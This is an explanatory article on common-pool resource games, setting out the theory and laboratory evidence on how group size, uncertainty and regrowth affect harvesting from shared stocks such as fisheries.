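# Common-pool resource games: how group size, anonymity and prosocial preferences affect harvesting

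## What is a common-pool resource game?

A common-pool resource game is a simplified model of several people harvesting from one stock, such as a fishery, a forest or a groundwater basin, in which each unit that one person takes lowers what the others can earn. Economists, psychologists and political scientists analyse these games mathematically and run them as experiments, usually with volunteers who harvest tokens and exchange them for money. Real fisheries differ from one another in many ways at once, but in the laboratory an experimenter can change one condition, such as the number of harvesters, whether they know who the others are, or how much they gain by taking more, and hold the rest fixed.

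### The resource and its two properties

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of and in which each unit one person takes is lost to the others. In her Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called the second property subtractability and used the two properties to sort goods into four types. Food and clothing are private goods because they are subtractable and a shopkeeper can easily refuse them to anyone who does not pay. A theatre can also turn people away, but one spectator takes little from the next, so Ostrom called it a toll good. National defence and weather forecasts are public goods because it is hard to exclude any resident and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Fisheries, irrigation systems and the global atmosphere are common-pool resources because they are hard to close off, like public goods,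 but subtractable, like private goods. The term applies whether the resource belongs to a government, a company, a village or nobody.

The experimental games differ in the same way. In a public goods game, players pay into a shared fund and split its returns equally, regardless of how much each paid. In a common-pool game, a player's return grows with their own harvest, so heavy harvesters take a larger share of the total, but their harvesting also reduces that total. The two games are mathematically equivalent with some linear payoffs but not in general, so a result from a public goods game may not apply to harvesting.

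In *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, Gardner, Ostrom and Walker call the sharing of a resource a dilemma only when the users' choices leave them worse off than some other feasible set of choices would. Many people can draw on the same stock without harm if demand is low or if they already have workable rules.

### From the fishery to the laboratory

The economic argument dates from 1954, when H. Scott Gordon published a theory of the open-access fishery. As Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) summarised this line of theory, harvesters look at the average return from the resource and ignore the losses their harvesting causes to others. They keep adding effort until the average return is no higher than the cost. At that point the group earns no rent, meaning it earns no more from the resource than the same effort would earn elsewhere.

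The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. His example was a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains by adding animals but the combined herds ruin the grass. Ostrom and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, quoted his remedy as "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". They objected that he pictured the users as trapped in a situation they could not change.

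Ostrom and her collaborators screened more than 500 field case studies and found comparable information on 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. No government managed any of the fishing groups, but 33 of them had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. But case studies like these differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered.

Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002) recount in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* that psychologists spent much of the 1960s on two-person games, especially the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Jorgenson and Papciak published the first experimental common-pool game in 1981. Later that decade, Ostrom joined the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker to build a laboratory version of Gordon's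 fishery.

### The investment game

In the investment form of the common-pool resource game, players put tokens into harvesting, and the average return falls as total harvesting rises. The version that became standard appeared in Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) sets out its payoffs. Each of eight players has 10 tokens in some sessions and 25 in others, and privately splits them between the common resource and an outside use that pays 5 per token. If the players put a total of X tokens into the resource, it returns 23X − 0.25X², which is divided among them in proportion to the tokens each put in.

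The average return per token is therefore 23 − 0.25X. The first token brings in almost 23, and every further token, whoever adds it, lowers the return on all the others by a quarter of a unit. A player who starts with e tokens and puts in x of them earns

5(e − x) + x(23 − 0.25X) = 5e + 18x − 0.25xX.

The rent is the group's total earnings minus the 5e that each player could have earned by putting every token outside, which comes to 18X − 0.25X². It is largest when one more token adds exactly 5 to the joint return, the same as it would earn outside. This happens when 23 − 0.5X = 5, so X = 36. This is the social optimum, the total harvest that gives the group the highest combined earnings. The rent there is 324, or 40.5 per player if they share the harvest equally at 4.5 tokens each.

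Players who care only about their own earnings will not stay at the optimum. Suppose one of them adds a single token, raising the total to 37. That player's rent rises from 40.5 to about 48.1, a gain of 7.6. The other seven each lose a little over 1.1, or 7.9 in total. Every player therefore has a reason to add a token, even though doing so slightly reduces the group's total earnings.

If the other seven players put in a total of O tokens, a player who cares only about money does best by putting in 36 − O/2, as long as he or she has that many. This best choice falls as the others put in more. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, one choice is best whatever the other player does. When each of the eight puts in 8 tokens, all are making their best reply, since 36 − 56/2 = 8. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who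 moved from 8 tokens to 7 or 9 would lose a quarter of a unit. If all eight moved to 7 together, each player's rent would rise from 16 to 28.

| Outcome | Total tokens | Average return per token | Group rent | Share of maximum rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 36 | 14 | 324 | 100% |
| Nash equilibrium, eight players | 64 | 7 | 128 | 39.5% |
| Gordon's open access | 72 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

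Eight self-interested players thus lose about three fifths of the available rent. They keep the rest because each receives an eighth of the harvest and so bears part of the damage. With more players, the equilibrium moves closer to 72.

### What the players did

In the experiments, subjects played many rounds at computer terminals. After each round they learned the group's total investment but not what any one person had invested, and in the baseline sessions they could not talk. Investment rose until the rent had shrunk, then the players cut back, the rent recovered, and investment rose again. These swings tended to get smaller as a session went on.

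Ostrom said in her Nobel lecture that subjects invested even more than the equilibrium predicts, and that their earnings rose only slowly toward the equilibrium level. Falk and colleagues focused on the last round, when players have the most experience and no later rounds to consider, and judged that the equilibrium described the totals quite well. In that round, three groups with 10 tokens per player invested 60, 63 and 70 tokens, and three groups with 25 tokens per player invested 63, 64 and 78. Both descriptions fit a process that starts with heavy overinvestment and settles near the equilibrium of 64. None of the six groups came close to 36, the total that maximizes group earnings. The group that invested 78 exceeded even Gordon's open-access point, and its members would have earned more that round if they had all invested nothing in the resource.

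In these experiments, groups that could not communicate earned on average 34 percent of the maximum rent with 10 tokens per player and 21 percent with 25. In theory, the size of the endowment should make no difference, because the equilibrium choice is 8 tokens in both cases. A likely reason for the gap is that larger endowments leave more room for costly mistakes. Eight players can invest at most 80 tokens in total when each has 10, compared with 200 when each has 25.

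A total near 64 is weaker evidence about motives than it looks, because some players may have put in far more than 8 and others far less. It also doesn't show that everyone was selfish. Falk and colleagues modelled players who dislike unequal earnings and found that, if all eight are to choose the same harvest, one purely selfish member is enough to rule out anything better than the selfish equilibrium. Subjects also find the arithmetic hard, and Apesteguia found in 2006 that results in games of this type depended little on whether players knew the payoff function. It is therefore difficult to interpret a small change in investment as a considered response to a change in incentives.

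### The request game

The request game has been more common than the investment game since about 2000, partly because it is simpler. Players ask for any amount from a pool of known size. They all get what they asked for if the requests add up to no more than the pool; otherwise, they all get nothing.

Suppose five players share a pool of 100. If each asks for 20, no player can do better by changing their request alone, because asking for 21 destroys the pool and asking for 19 gives up a unit. The same holds if one player asks for 40 and the other four ask for 15 each, and for every other set of requests that adds up to exactly 100. These are all Nash equilibria, and they are efficient in the sense that the group collects the entire pool. There are also equilibria in which the pool is destroyed. If all five ask for 100, no single player can save the pool by asking for less, so no one gains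 by changing.

The request game is therefore a coordination problem. In the investment game, self-interested players miss the social optimum even when each knows exactly what the others will do. In the request game, a player who knew the others' requests would ask for the remainder, and the group would lose nothing. But players must guess, and each would like the large share. A pool of this kind may collapse because of greed, or because eight or ten players with moderate requests each guessed slightly wrong. Low requests can also be wasteful, since the group earns nothing from whatever nobody requests.

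### When the stock regrows

In both games described so far, every round starts afresh. In a dynamic game, as with real fish and trees, the stock that players leave behind determines how much they find in the next round. Kopelman and colleagues describe a typical session in which participants act as commercial fishers over ten seasons. If the fish fall below a certain level, they reproduce more slowly and there may be less for everybody.

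The regrowth rate determines what counts as overharvesting. For example, a lake might hold at most 120 fish, with the fish left after each season multiplying by 1.2. A group that catches 20 leaves 100, which grow back to 120, so it can catch 20 every season indefinitely. A group that catches 40 each season has 96 fish in the second season, 67 in the third and 33 in the fourth, too few for another catch of 40. If the fish multiply by 1.5, catching 40 each season is sustainable. Pavitt and colleagues compared these two rates in the laboratory in 2005. Groups with the faster regrowth earned more relative to the best sustainable harvest, and their members harvested more equally.

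The dilemma can vanish if the resource regrows fast enough. In the model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, players in equilibrium preserve the resource indefinitely if its regrowth rate is above a certain threshold, while lower rates lead to depletion. In the accompanying laboratory tests, a favourable regrowth rate was necessary for good management but did not guarantee it.

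### The review of 123 experiments

The broadest survey of this work is a narrative review of 123 experimental studies published between 1980 and 2021. It covers investment games, request games and their dynamic versions, if the experimenters changed either a natural feature of the resource, such as its size or the number of harvesters, or a rule or institution, such as communication or fines. The reviewers excluded pure field observation and studies concerned only with players' characteristics, including how prosocial they are, so the review addresses group size far more directly than prosocial preferences.

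The reviewers counted how many papers reported that each feature significantly increased harvesting, significantly reduced it, or had no effect. Some counts are lopsided enough to be persuasive. All 16 studies of uncertainty about the size of the pool, for instance, found that it increased harvesting. Mixed counts are much harder to interpret. Suppose a feature does raise harvests, but each experiment is so small that it has only a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect. Ten such experiments will on average produce three significant results and seven null ones, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the effect is doubtful. Some of the studies counted here are that kind of small experiment. Pavitt and colleagues (2006), for example, found no significant difference in harvests when some players had higher limits than others, but noted that their study was too small to test the question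 properly.

A meta-analysis would instead estimate the size of the effect in each study and combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Ten small positive effects, none of them significant alone, can together provide clear evidence. The reviewers chose the narrative form because the studies vary so many things, and they said their next project would be a meta-analysis of individual players' data. They also did not present their survey as a systematic review, unlike *How well do economic games model collective climate action* (2026), which covers 165 sources and followed a plan registered in advance.

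Changes in harvesting are also hard to interpret when the number of players changes. If four people share a pool that eight people shared before, each can take twice as much without any loss to the group. A larger harvest per person may therefore be efficient, and to judge whether it is, researchers must compare it with the social optimum for that group size.

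## What does theory predict as the number of harvesters grows?

Theory predicts that selfish players in the investment game keep a smaller share of the available rent as their number grows. Two players lose about a tenth of it, and a hundred lose nearly all of it. But in the request game, selfish players can collect the whole pool no matter how many there are.

### The investment game with n players

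In the eight-player game described above, a token in the resource earns 18 − 0.25X more than it would outside, where X is the total number of tokens in the resource. A player who adds a token gains that amount, but the extra token also lowers the return on all the others by a quarter of a unit. If n players harvest equally, each owns X/n of the tokens and bears only that part of the damage. A selfish player therefore stops adding tokens when

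18 − 0.25X − 0.25(X/n) = 0,

which gives X = 72n/(n + 1). Rent vanishes at 72 tokens, so the equilibrium total is n/(n + 1) of that level. A sole owner (n = 1) bears all the damage and stops at 36, the social optimum.

At the equilibrium total, the group's rent is 1296n/(n + 1)². The maximum rent is 324, so the players keep 4n/(n + 1)² of it.

| Players | Efficient tokens per player | Equilibrium tokens per player | Equilibrium total | Share of maximum rent |
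|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 48 | 89% |
| 4 | 9 | 14.4 | 57.6 | 64% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 64 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 71.3 | 4% |

These figures allow fractional tokens and assume players have as many tokens as they want to use. The shares in the last column hold for any resource whose average return falls linearly. If an experimenter doubles the resource whenever the group doubles, the efficient harvest per player stays constant, but the share of rent that selfish players keep still falls.

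The same mathematics appears in Augustin Cournot's 1838 theory of two firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to make. *A constraint-based framework to study rationality, competition and cooperation in fisheries* (Mullon, 2016) describes Gordon's fishery as an application of that theory. The welfare consequences differ, because customers benefit from lower prices when Cournot's firms produce more, but nobody gains the rent that is lost when players in the investment game put in more tokens.

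If the tokens stand for boats, the gross return of 23X − 0.25X² stands for the catch. Two selfish players catch 528 in total and eight catch 448, so the larger fleet catches less fish. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) presents a more extreme result, using a model in which the fish spread through the water and reproduce. The model has an equilibrium in which the total catch falls toward zero as the number of players rises.

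So far the number of players has been fixed, but in an open fishery it depends on how profitable fishing is. Suppose anyone can join the investment game by paying an entry cost. Each player's equilibrium rent is 1296/(n + 1)², so players keep joining until that rent just covers the cost. An entry cost of 16 attracts 8 players and a cost of 1 attracts 35. In both cases, the combined entry costs equal the total rent left after overharvesting. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, describe the general result that as the entry cost shrinks toward zero, the number of entrants grows without limit and the total rent disappears.

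### Measuring cooperation in groups of different sizes

In equilibrium, each player harvests 24 tokens in a pair and 8 in a group of eight. Large groups still waste far more of the rent, so their lower individual harvests could be mistaken for restraint. The efficient harvest per person falls as well, from 18 tokens to 4.5. A harvest of 8 tokens is therefore less than half the efficient amount in a pair, almost exactly the efficient amount in a group of four, and the selfish choice in a group of eight.

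One solution is to score a group's total on a scale where 0 is the social optimum and 1 is the selfish equilibrium for a group of that size. A total of 50 tokens scores 0.5 with eight players, 0.65 with four and 1.17 with two. The pair scores above 1 because it harvested more than two selfish players would. Yet all three groups earn the same rent, 85 percent of the maximum.

The share of rent measures how well a group did, and the scale measures how far its members departed from selfish behaviour. If larger groups lose more rent in an experiment, that doesn't show that their members care less about one another, because selfish players would also lose more rent in larger groups.

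### How patience can sustain cooperation

Selfish players can earn more than in the one-round equilibrium if they play repeatedly. Suppose they all harvest the efficient amount until someone takes more, and then all play the selfish equilibrium in every later round. This threat deters overharvesting only if players value future earnings enough. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round's earnings relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

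With eight players, each earns a rent of 40.5 per round while cooperation lasts. The other seven put in 31.5 tokens in total, and a cheat does best by putting in 20.25, which earns 102.5 in that round. Cooperation then ends, and the cheat earns 16 per round. Cheating therefore gains 62 once and loses 24.5 in every later round, a loss worth 24.5δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. The loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is 0.72 or more. In a pair, cheating gains only 20.25 and loses 18 per round afterwards, so a δ of 0.53 is enough to deter it.

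For n players, the general condition is

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

This threshold equals 1/(1 + s), where s is the share of rent that remains in the selfish equilibrium. Larger groups have more to lose if cooperation breaks down, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so the threshold rises from 0.61 for four players to 0.96 for a hundred. If each round has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and players don't otherwise discount the future, the threat can sustain cooperation in groups of up to 13.

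The threshold also depends on how much a player can gain by cheating. A player with only 10 tokens cannot invest 20.25, so the best available deviation earns 76.25 instead of 102.5. This lowers the threshold for eight players from 0.72 to 0.59. A cap on fishing capacity can therefore help sustain cooperation even if it is too high to change the selfish equilibrium.

But the condition shows only that cooperation is possible. Playing the selfish equilibrium in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the players are. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails. Selfish players have no reason to hold back in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

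A permanent return to the selfish equilibrium isn't the harshest possible punishment either. *Cooperation in the Commons* (Polasky, Tarui and colleagues, 2006) looks for the harshest credible punishment in a game with a regrowing resource, because the threat of that punishment supports cooperation over the widest range of discount rates, growth rates, prices and group sizes.

Real players may not use such strategies even when they would work. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) gave subjects a game in which strategies that respond to past behaviour could have supported an efficient outcome. Subjects found it difficult to cooperate, and even when cooperation offered large gains, the most common behaviour was consistent with equilibrium strategies that ignore the history of play. The thresholds are therefore better evidence that cooperation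 gets harder as groups grow than that it will break down at a particular size.

### The fish war

Larger groups also do more damage when the stock carries over from one season to the next. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) analysed a dynamic game in which two parties fish from one population, knowing that today's catches affect tomorrow's stock. *Fish Wars with Many Players* (Mazalov and Rettieva, 2010) extended this game to larger groups.

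The stock is measured relative to its level when nobody fishes, which is set to 1. If the players leave an amount y in the water at the end of a season, the next season begins with y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each player values a catch by its logarithm, so a 10 percent increase is worth the same whether the catch is small or large. If δ is the players' discount factor, a joint owner who managed the fishery for everyone would leave a share k = αδ of the stock each season, whatever the number of players.

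Selfish players leave less. A fish left in the water will add to everyone's future catch, but each player counts only their own part of that benefit. In equilibrium, each catches (1 − k)/k fish for every fish that remains at the end of the season. The share of the stock left to regrow is therefore

k/(n − (n − 1)k).

If k = 0.8, each player takes one fish for every four left. A sole owner catches one fish in five, leaving 0.8 of the stock. Two players together catch two in six and leave 0.67, and eight together catch eight in twelve and leave 0.33.

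The damage compounds over the years. If α = 5/6 and δ = 0.96, then k = 0.8, and the stock under joint management settles at 33 percent of its unfished size. It settles at 13 percent with two selfish players and 0.4 percent with eight. The eight then catch only about 4 percent as much per year as they would under joint management, although they value the future almost as much as the present.

Less far-sighted players would do more damage to the resource. Djiguemde (2020), in *A Survey on Dynamic Common Pool Resources*, distinguishes equilibrium players, who consider how their harvest affects the future stock, from myopic players, who ignore this effect. A group can therefore overharvest because its members are selfish, short-sighted, or both.

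In the fish war model, very small stocks regrow extremely fast, so the model cannot show a population dying out. It also assumes that players respond only to the current stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed players to respond to past catches as well and worked out when this leads to an efficient outcome.

### Heads and decision makers

In these formulas, n is the number of independent decision makers, which may be smaller than the number of people fishing. If four of the eight players in the fish war act together, and the other four know it, the four partners jointly catch as much as one outsider. The share of the stock left to regrow then rises from 0.33 to 0.44, the same as with five independent players.

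But each outsider catches four times as much as each partner. The outsiders also catch more than they did before the agreement, because the partners' restraint leaves them more fish. If the outsiders didn't know about the agreement and kept to their old catches, 0.53 of the stock would remain.

This makes partial agreements fragile. In *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, Rettieva models two connected fishing regions, using values typical of fish in the lakes of Karelia, in north-western Russia. When all the players chose their catches at the same time, at least one member of any coalition of two or more would have gained by leaving. Merging eight fleets into four under common ownership would avoid this problem, unlike an agreement among eight separate owners.

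### Why the request game is different

In the request game, equal requests that add up to exactly the size of the pool are an equilibrium for selfish players, whether there are two of them or a hundred. The theory therefore does not imply that a larger group must cause a loss.

Larger groups have more chances to make a mistake. If each player has a 5 percent chance of asking for slightly too much, and nobody asks for less than an equal share, the pool survives 90 percent of the time with two players, 66 percent with eight and less than 1 percent with a hundred.

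Uncertainty about the size of the pool makes group size matter again, even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be any size from 90 to 110, and the players want to maximize their expected earnings. Four players can each ask for 22.5, which adds up to the safe total of 90. A player who asked for one unit more would take a 5 percent risk of losing 22.5 to gain 1, which would lower their expected earnings.

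With eight players, an equal share of the safe total is only 11.25, so each has less to lose and the same bet becomes attractive. In equilibrium they ask for about 98 in total, and the pool survives 61 percent of the time. Their combined expected earnings are about 60, a third less than the 90 they could have had for certain.

If the pool could be any size from zero up to some maximum, the expected earnings would have the same form as the rent in the investment game. The n players would then earn exactly 4n/(n + 1)² of the highest expected total they could earn. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the exact size of the pool. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014) note in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas* that people manage most common-pool resources under environmental uncertainty.

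### When selfish players preserve the stock

Fast regrowth can also remove the dilemma. In a game with two rounds, for example, each fish left after the first might become g fish in the second, when the n players divide the stock equally. The group gains by waiting whenever g is greater than 1. But a player who leaves one fish gets back only g/n of a fish, so a selfish player waits only if g is greater than n. With two players the stock must more than double between rounds, and with eight it must grow more than eightfold. Even then, a player gains by waiting only if the others don't empty the stock first.

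*The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, models a game that lasts more than two rounds. Selfish players again preserve the stock only if it regrows fast enough. In the paper's experiment, groups with fast regrowth also needed enough members who were willing to follow rules in order to preserve the stock.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Mitra and Sorger about resources that a group would want to preserve. Selfish users preserve such a resource if its growth rate is above a threshold and ruin it if the rate is below, and this threshold rises with the number of users. A fishery that is safe with five boats may therefore fail with fifty, even if its biology has not changed.

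In their own model, Dasgupta and colleagues found that even people who ignore their effect on the stock may harvest it at the best possible rate, because harvesting takes effort and each person therefore wants only a limited amount. For example, if a fishery can supply at most 1,000 tonnes a year indefinitely and each household finds it worth catching 10 tonnes, up to 100 households can keep catching as much as they want without any rules, provided the stock starts at its unfished size.

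The outcome changes abruptly at the limit of 100 households. With 100, the stock settles at about half its natural size in the standard version of the model, but with 101 it eventually falls to zero. The decline almost stops when regrowth peaks and nearly matches the catch, then speeds up again. Cheaper boats could also exhaust the stock without any newcomers. If they led each household to catch 12.5 tonnes, the fishery could support only 80 households. In the investment game, the change is gradual, and each additional player reduces the group's rent a little further.

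## Do larger groups overharvest in experiments?

The review of 123 experiments includes seven papers that varied the number of harvesters. Two found that larger groups harvested more, and five found no significant effect. The reviewers describe five of the seven papers individually. Most of those used request games, some with a pool that regrows between rounds, and none used the investment game, in which selfish players lose more rent as their number grows.

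### Three harvesters or six

Allison and Messick (1985) ran a dynamic request game with groups of three and groups of six. The groups of three kept their pools going longer and earned substantially more. The gap shrank when players did the task a second time, as members of the larger groups took less and their pools lasted longer, while the groups of three did not improve. Practice helped most when players harvested alone from a private pool before joining a group.

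Messick and McClelland (1983) had earlier compared lone harvesters with groups of three and six, also using a regrowing pool. The lone harvesters' pools lasted 31 rounds on average, longer than the groups' pools, according to a textbook from Lumen Learning. Hine (1990), in *The Commons Dilemma*, reports that groups of both sizes began with large harvests that soon fell to the level of the lone harvesters, who took about the same amount throughout. A lone harvester faces no dilemma, so comparing one person with three shows the effect of sharing a resource at all more than the effect of adding people to a group that already shares one.

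Both experiments also leave open a simpler explanation. Researchers usually give larger groups larger pools, so that each person's fair share stays the same. Messick and McClelland suggested that players may look only at the size of the pool and forget how many others are using it, an error known as the big pool illusion. Suppose the pool starts with 60 units per player, so three players see 180 units and six see 360. If every player takes a tenth of what they see, each takes 18 units in the small group and 36 in the large one. The small group then removes 30 percent of its pool in the first round, and the large group removes 60 percent.

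The illusion should cause the most overharvesting in the early rounds, when the two pools differ most in size. Groups in both experiments did overharvest mainly in those rounds, but they would also have done so if players needed time to learn how the pool behaves. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by displaying the pool as an amount per person.

### A pool of uncertain size

In *Positional order and group size effects in resource dilemmas with uncertain resources* (1995), Budescu and colleagues compared groups of two, three and five players, keeping the average pool size the same. Each player made one request, knowing how likely each pool size was but not the actual size. When players made their requests at the same time, larger groups asked for more in total and destroyed the pool more often.

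Theory predicts that selfish players will also destroy the pool more often in larger groups, so the higher rate of collapse is not evidence that people in larger groups care less about one another. For example, if all pool sizes from zero to some maximum were equally likely, the chance of destroying the pool in equilibrium would be 67 percent with two players, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

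Group size was also a side issue in these experiments. Budescu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people's place in the order of play affects their requests even when they cannot see what earlier players requested, and they found that it does. The comparison between group sizes comes from the baseline sessions, which had no order of play.

### Experiments that found no difference

Brewer and Kramer (1986) gave 88 undergraduates a shared-pool task and told them they belonged to either a small or a large group. *On the Role of Group Size in Social Dilemmas* (Romano, Merlone and colleagues, 2016) gives the two sizes as seven and 31, so the larger group is well outside the usual range. Some students decided how much to take from the pool, while others decided how much to contribute to it, in a public goods version with equivalent payoffs.

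Group size had no effect on the students who harvested, but among those who contributed, members of large groups kept more for themselves than members of small groups. Romano and colleagues report Brewer and Kramer's explanation that a large group makes the shared loss more vivid to people who are harvesting, while people who are contributing feel that someone else will do it. Brewer and Kramer proposed this after seeing the result, and the experiment did not test it separately.

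The students were probably not playing in real groups of 31. Brewer and Kramer divided 88 students among eight conditions, or about 11 per condition, and Hine notes that the feedback about the pool was false. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to being told that their group is large, but not whether overharvesting would escalate in a real group of 31, because no student's harvest changed what the others saw.

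Pavitt and Broomell (2016) used a dynamic request game with groups of three to eight people, who could talk between rounds. Group size did not correlate significantly with how long the pool lasted or how much the group earned. They had assumed that larger groups would do worse if nobody could talk, but did not test this. Talking may therefore have removed a disadvantage of larger groups, or there may have been no disadvantage. Janssen, Anderies and Joshi (2011) also found similar average earnings in pairs and groups of five, in an irrigation game where players contributed to the pool and then took turns harvesting from it.

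### An early meta-analysis

Hine's thesis is more definite than the later review. Hine combined ten experiments on group size and found that larger groups tended to cooperate less or manage the resource less well, with an average correlation of −0.31. Group size therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Hine calculated that a combined result this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if group size had no effect.

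Several of the experiments were prisoner's dilemmas with more than two players, and the effect was stronger in those than in harvesting games. Hine sorted all 14 statistical tests by game, shown in the first three rows of the table, and most of the same tests by what the experimenters measured, shown in the remaining rows. A negative number means that larger groups did worse.

| Tests included | Average correlation | Number of tests |
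|---|---|---|
| Regrowing pool | −0.23 | 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with several players | −0.35 | 4 |
| Other games | −0.26 | 3 |
| Outcome: harvest per round | −0.07 | 5 |
| Outcome: rounds the pool lasted | −0.42 | 2 |
| Outcome: percentage of cooperative choices | −0.41 | 5 |

Group size had almost no relation to the harvest per round but a fairly strong relation to how long the pool lasted. Both results can be right, because small differences in harvest add up when a stock regrows. In the slower-growing lake described earlier, a catch of 20 fish a season is sustainable, but a group that catches 22 runs out after 13 full catches. A group's average harvest over the whole game may also look moderate even if it took too much at first, because it then had little left to take later. However, only two tests measured how long the pool lasted, so the figure of −0.42 is uncertain.

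Hine listed group size among eight influences with "especially robust" effects. Robustness here compares the average effect with how much the effect varies between studies. For group size, the average was only about a quarter larger than the variation, so the effect could still be close to zero in some experiments.

The correlation was −0.16 when the experimenters stressed that the task resembled a real resource problem and −0.38 when they did not. This gap may partly reflect differences between harvesting games and prisoner's dilemmas, since researchers often present a prisoner's dilemma as an abstract choice. Two tests in which the resource regrew unpredictably found no effect of group size. Hine suggested that such a pool may be so hard to manage that the number of players hardly matters.

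In prisoner's dilemmas, too, the gap in cooperation between small and large groups could change during a session. Komorita, Sweeney and Kravitz (1980) found that cooperation declined over time in groups of four, while groups of eight cooperated at a slightly lower but steady rate. An experiment that stopped early would have shown a larger advantage for the small groups.

### How much the null results show

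The best single estimate for harvesting games in Hine's thesis is the correlation of −0.23 for regrowing pools. If Brewer and Kramer divided their students evenly, about 22 harvesters believed they were in a small group and about 22 in a large one. A comparison of that size would detect a correlation of 0.23 only about a third of the time.

If each of the seven papers in the later review had the same one-in-three chance of finding a significant effect, we would expect two or three to find one, and two did. If group size made no difference, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that two or more of seven fair tests would wrongly show that larger groups do worse. Two significant results and five null results are therefore better evidence for a modest effect than for none. This calculation assumes that researchers published their results whatever they found and that all seven papers tested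 the same thing, although players could talk in one and received invented feedback in another.

Experiments on group size are small partly because they are expensive. Members of a group react to one another, so a group of six is closer to one independent observation than to six. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between groups of three and groups of six equivalent to a correlation of 0.23, an experimenter would need about 70 groups of each size, or 630 people.

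Even a very large experiment of this kind would cover only part of the range of group sizes that matters. Nearly all the groups in these studies had fewer than ten members. The one exception described here is Brewer and Kramer's group of 31, which probably existed only in the instructions given to participants. We can therefore learn little from the results about a fishery with fifty boats. If the harm from each extra harvester is small but keeps adding up, a difference that is barely visible between three people and six could be large between six and sixty. Most of the harm may instead come with the first few members, when people can no longer see what each of the others is doing.

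The choice of game also limits the conclusions. In a one-round request game with a pool of known size, finding no effect of group size would agree with the theory. In an investment game, selfish groups of three would keep 75 percent of the available rent and groups of six would keep 49 percent, a difference that should be easier to detect. A much more direct test would be an investment game with real groups of three, six and 30, played without communication, with results compared to the social optimum for each group size.

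### Why larger groups might take more

Allison and Messick concluded that members of a large group have trouble seeing how their own harvest affects the pool. Someone harvesting alone who takes five extra units sees the pool shrink by five. In a group of six, the other five players' harvests also change from round to round and hide the effect. The benefit of solo practice supports this explanation and is the closest the harvesting experiments come to isolating a single cause. But practising alone also teaches people how fast the pool regrows, which would help them in a group of any size.

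People may also feel that their choice matters less in a large group, even when it matters just as much. Kerr (1989) tested this with public goods games rather than harvesting games. The group received a benefit only if enough members contributed. According to Kopelman and colleagues, Kerr designed the task so that group size did not change one person's influence on the outcome. Members of small groups still felt more able to affect it. However, group size significantly changed actual cooperation in only the last of the three studies.

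Darley and Latané proposed a related idea, diffusion of responsibility, in 1968 after finding that people were less likely to help in an emergency when more bystanders were present. In a harvesting game, a member of a large group might take extra and expect the others to make up for it. None of the harvesting experiments described here isolates this cause, which would require changing how responsible people feel while keeping the number of harvesters and the effect of each harvest the same.

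Large groups are also more likely to include someone who overharvests regardless of what the others do. If one person in ten behaves this way, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is 27 percent for a group of three, 47 percent for a group of six and 96 percent for a group of 31. One such person can reduce the pool by more than their own harvest, because conditional cooperators may harvest more once they see the pool shrinking.

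It is also harder to discourage an overharvester in a large group. Romano and colleagues point out that in a two-person prisoner's dilemma, a player can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. In a harvesting game with six players, someone who takes more to punish one overharvester also hurts the four who held back. None of the experiments described here tests either explanation on its own. A researcher could test the first by putting the same number of computer players that always overharvest into groups of different sizes.

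Small groups may also find it easier to settle on a fair rule. Kopelman and colleagues cite Allison and others (1992), who found that members of small groups were more motivated to divide a resource equally than members of large groups. An equal split keeps the pool from collapsing in a request game, so a weaker desire for equality could cause a collapse even if nobody had become greedier.

### When the number of harvesters is unknown

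In a few experiments, players who did not know how many others were drawing on the pool tended to ask for less. Au and Ngai (2003) used a request game in which each player made one request, either in a fixed order or whenever they chose. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues concluded from two studies in *How many of us are there?* (2008) that uncertainty about group size does not necessarily harm the group. When their participants knew the group size, they based their requests on an equal division of the pool.

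People cannot work out an equal share if they don't know how many others there are, but they can request an amount that would be safe in the largest likely group. For example, suppose that either four or six people share a pool of 100. If each asks for 16, the pool does not collapse in either case. But four players would leave 36 units unclaimed, so fewer collapses do not always mean higher earnings.

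The theoretical paper *Group size uncertainty in common pool resource dilemmas* (Otsubo, 2025) supports the idea that such uncertainty can protect a resource. It extends the standard request game with a pool of uncertain size to cases in which the number of players is also uncertain. In this model, uncertainty about the number of players makes them less likely to destroy the pool.

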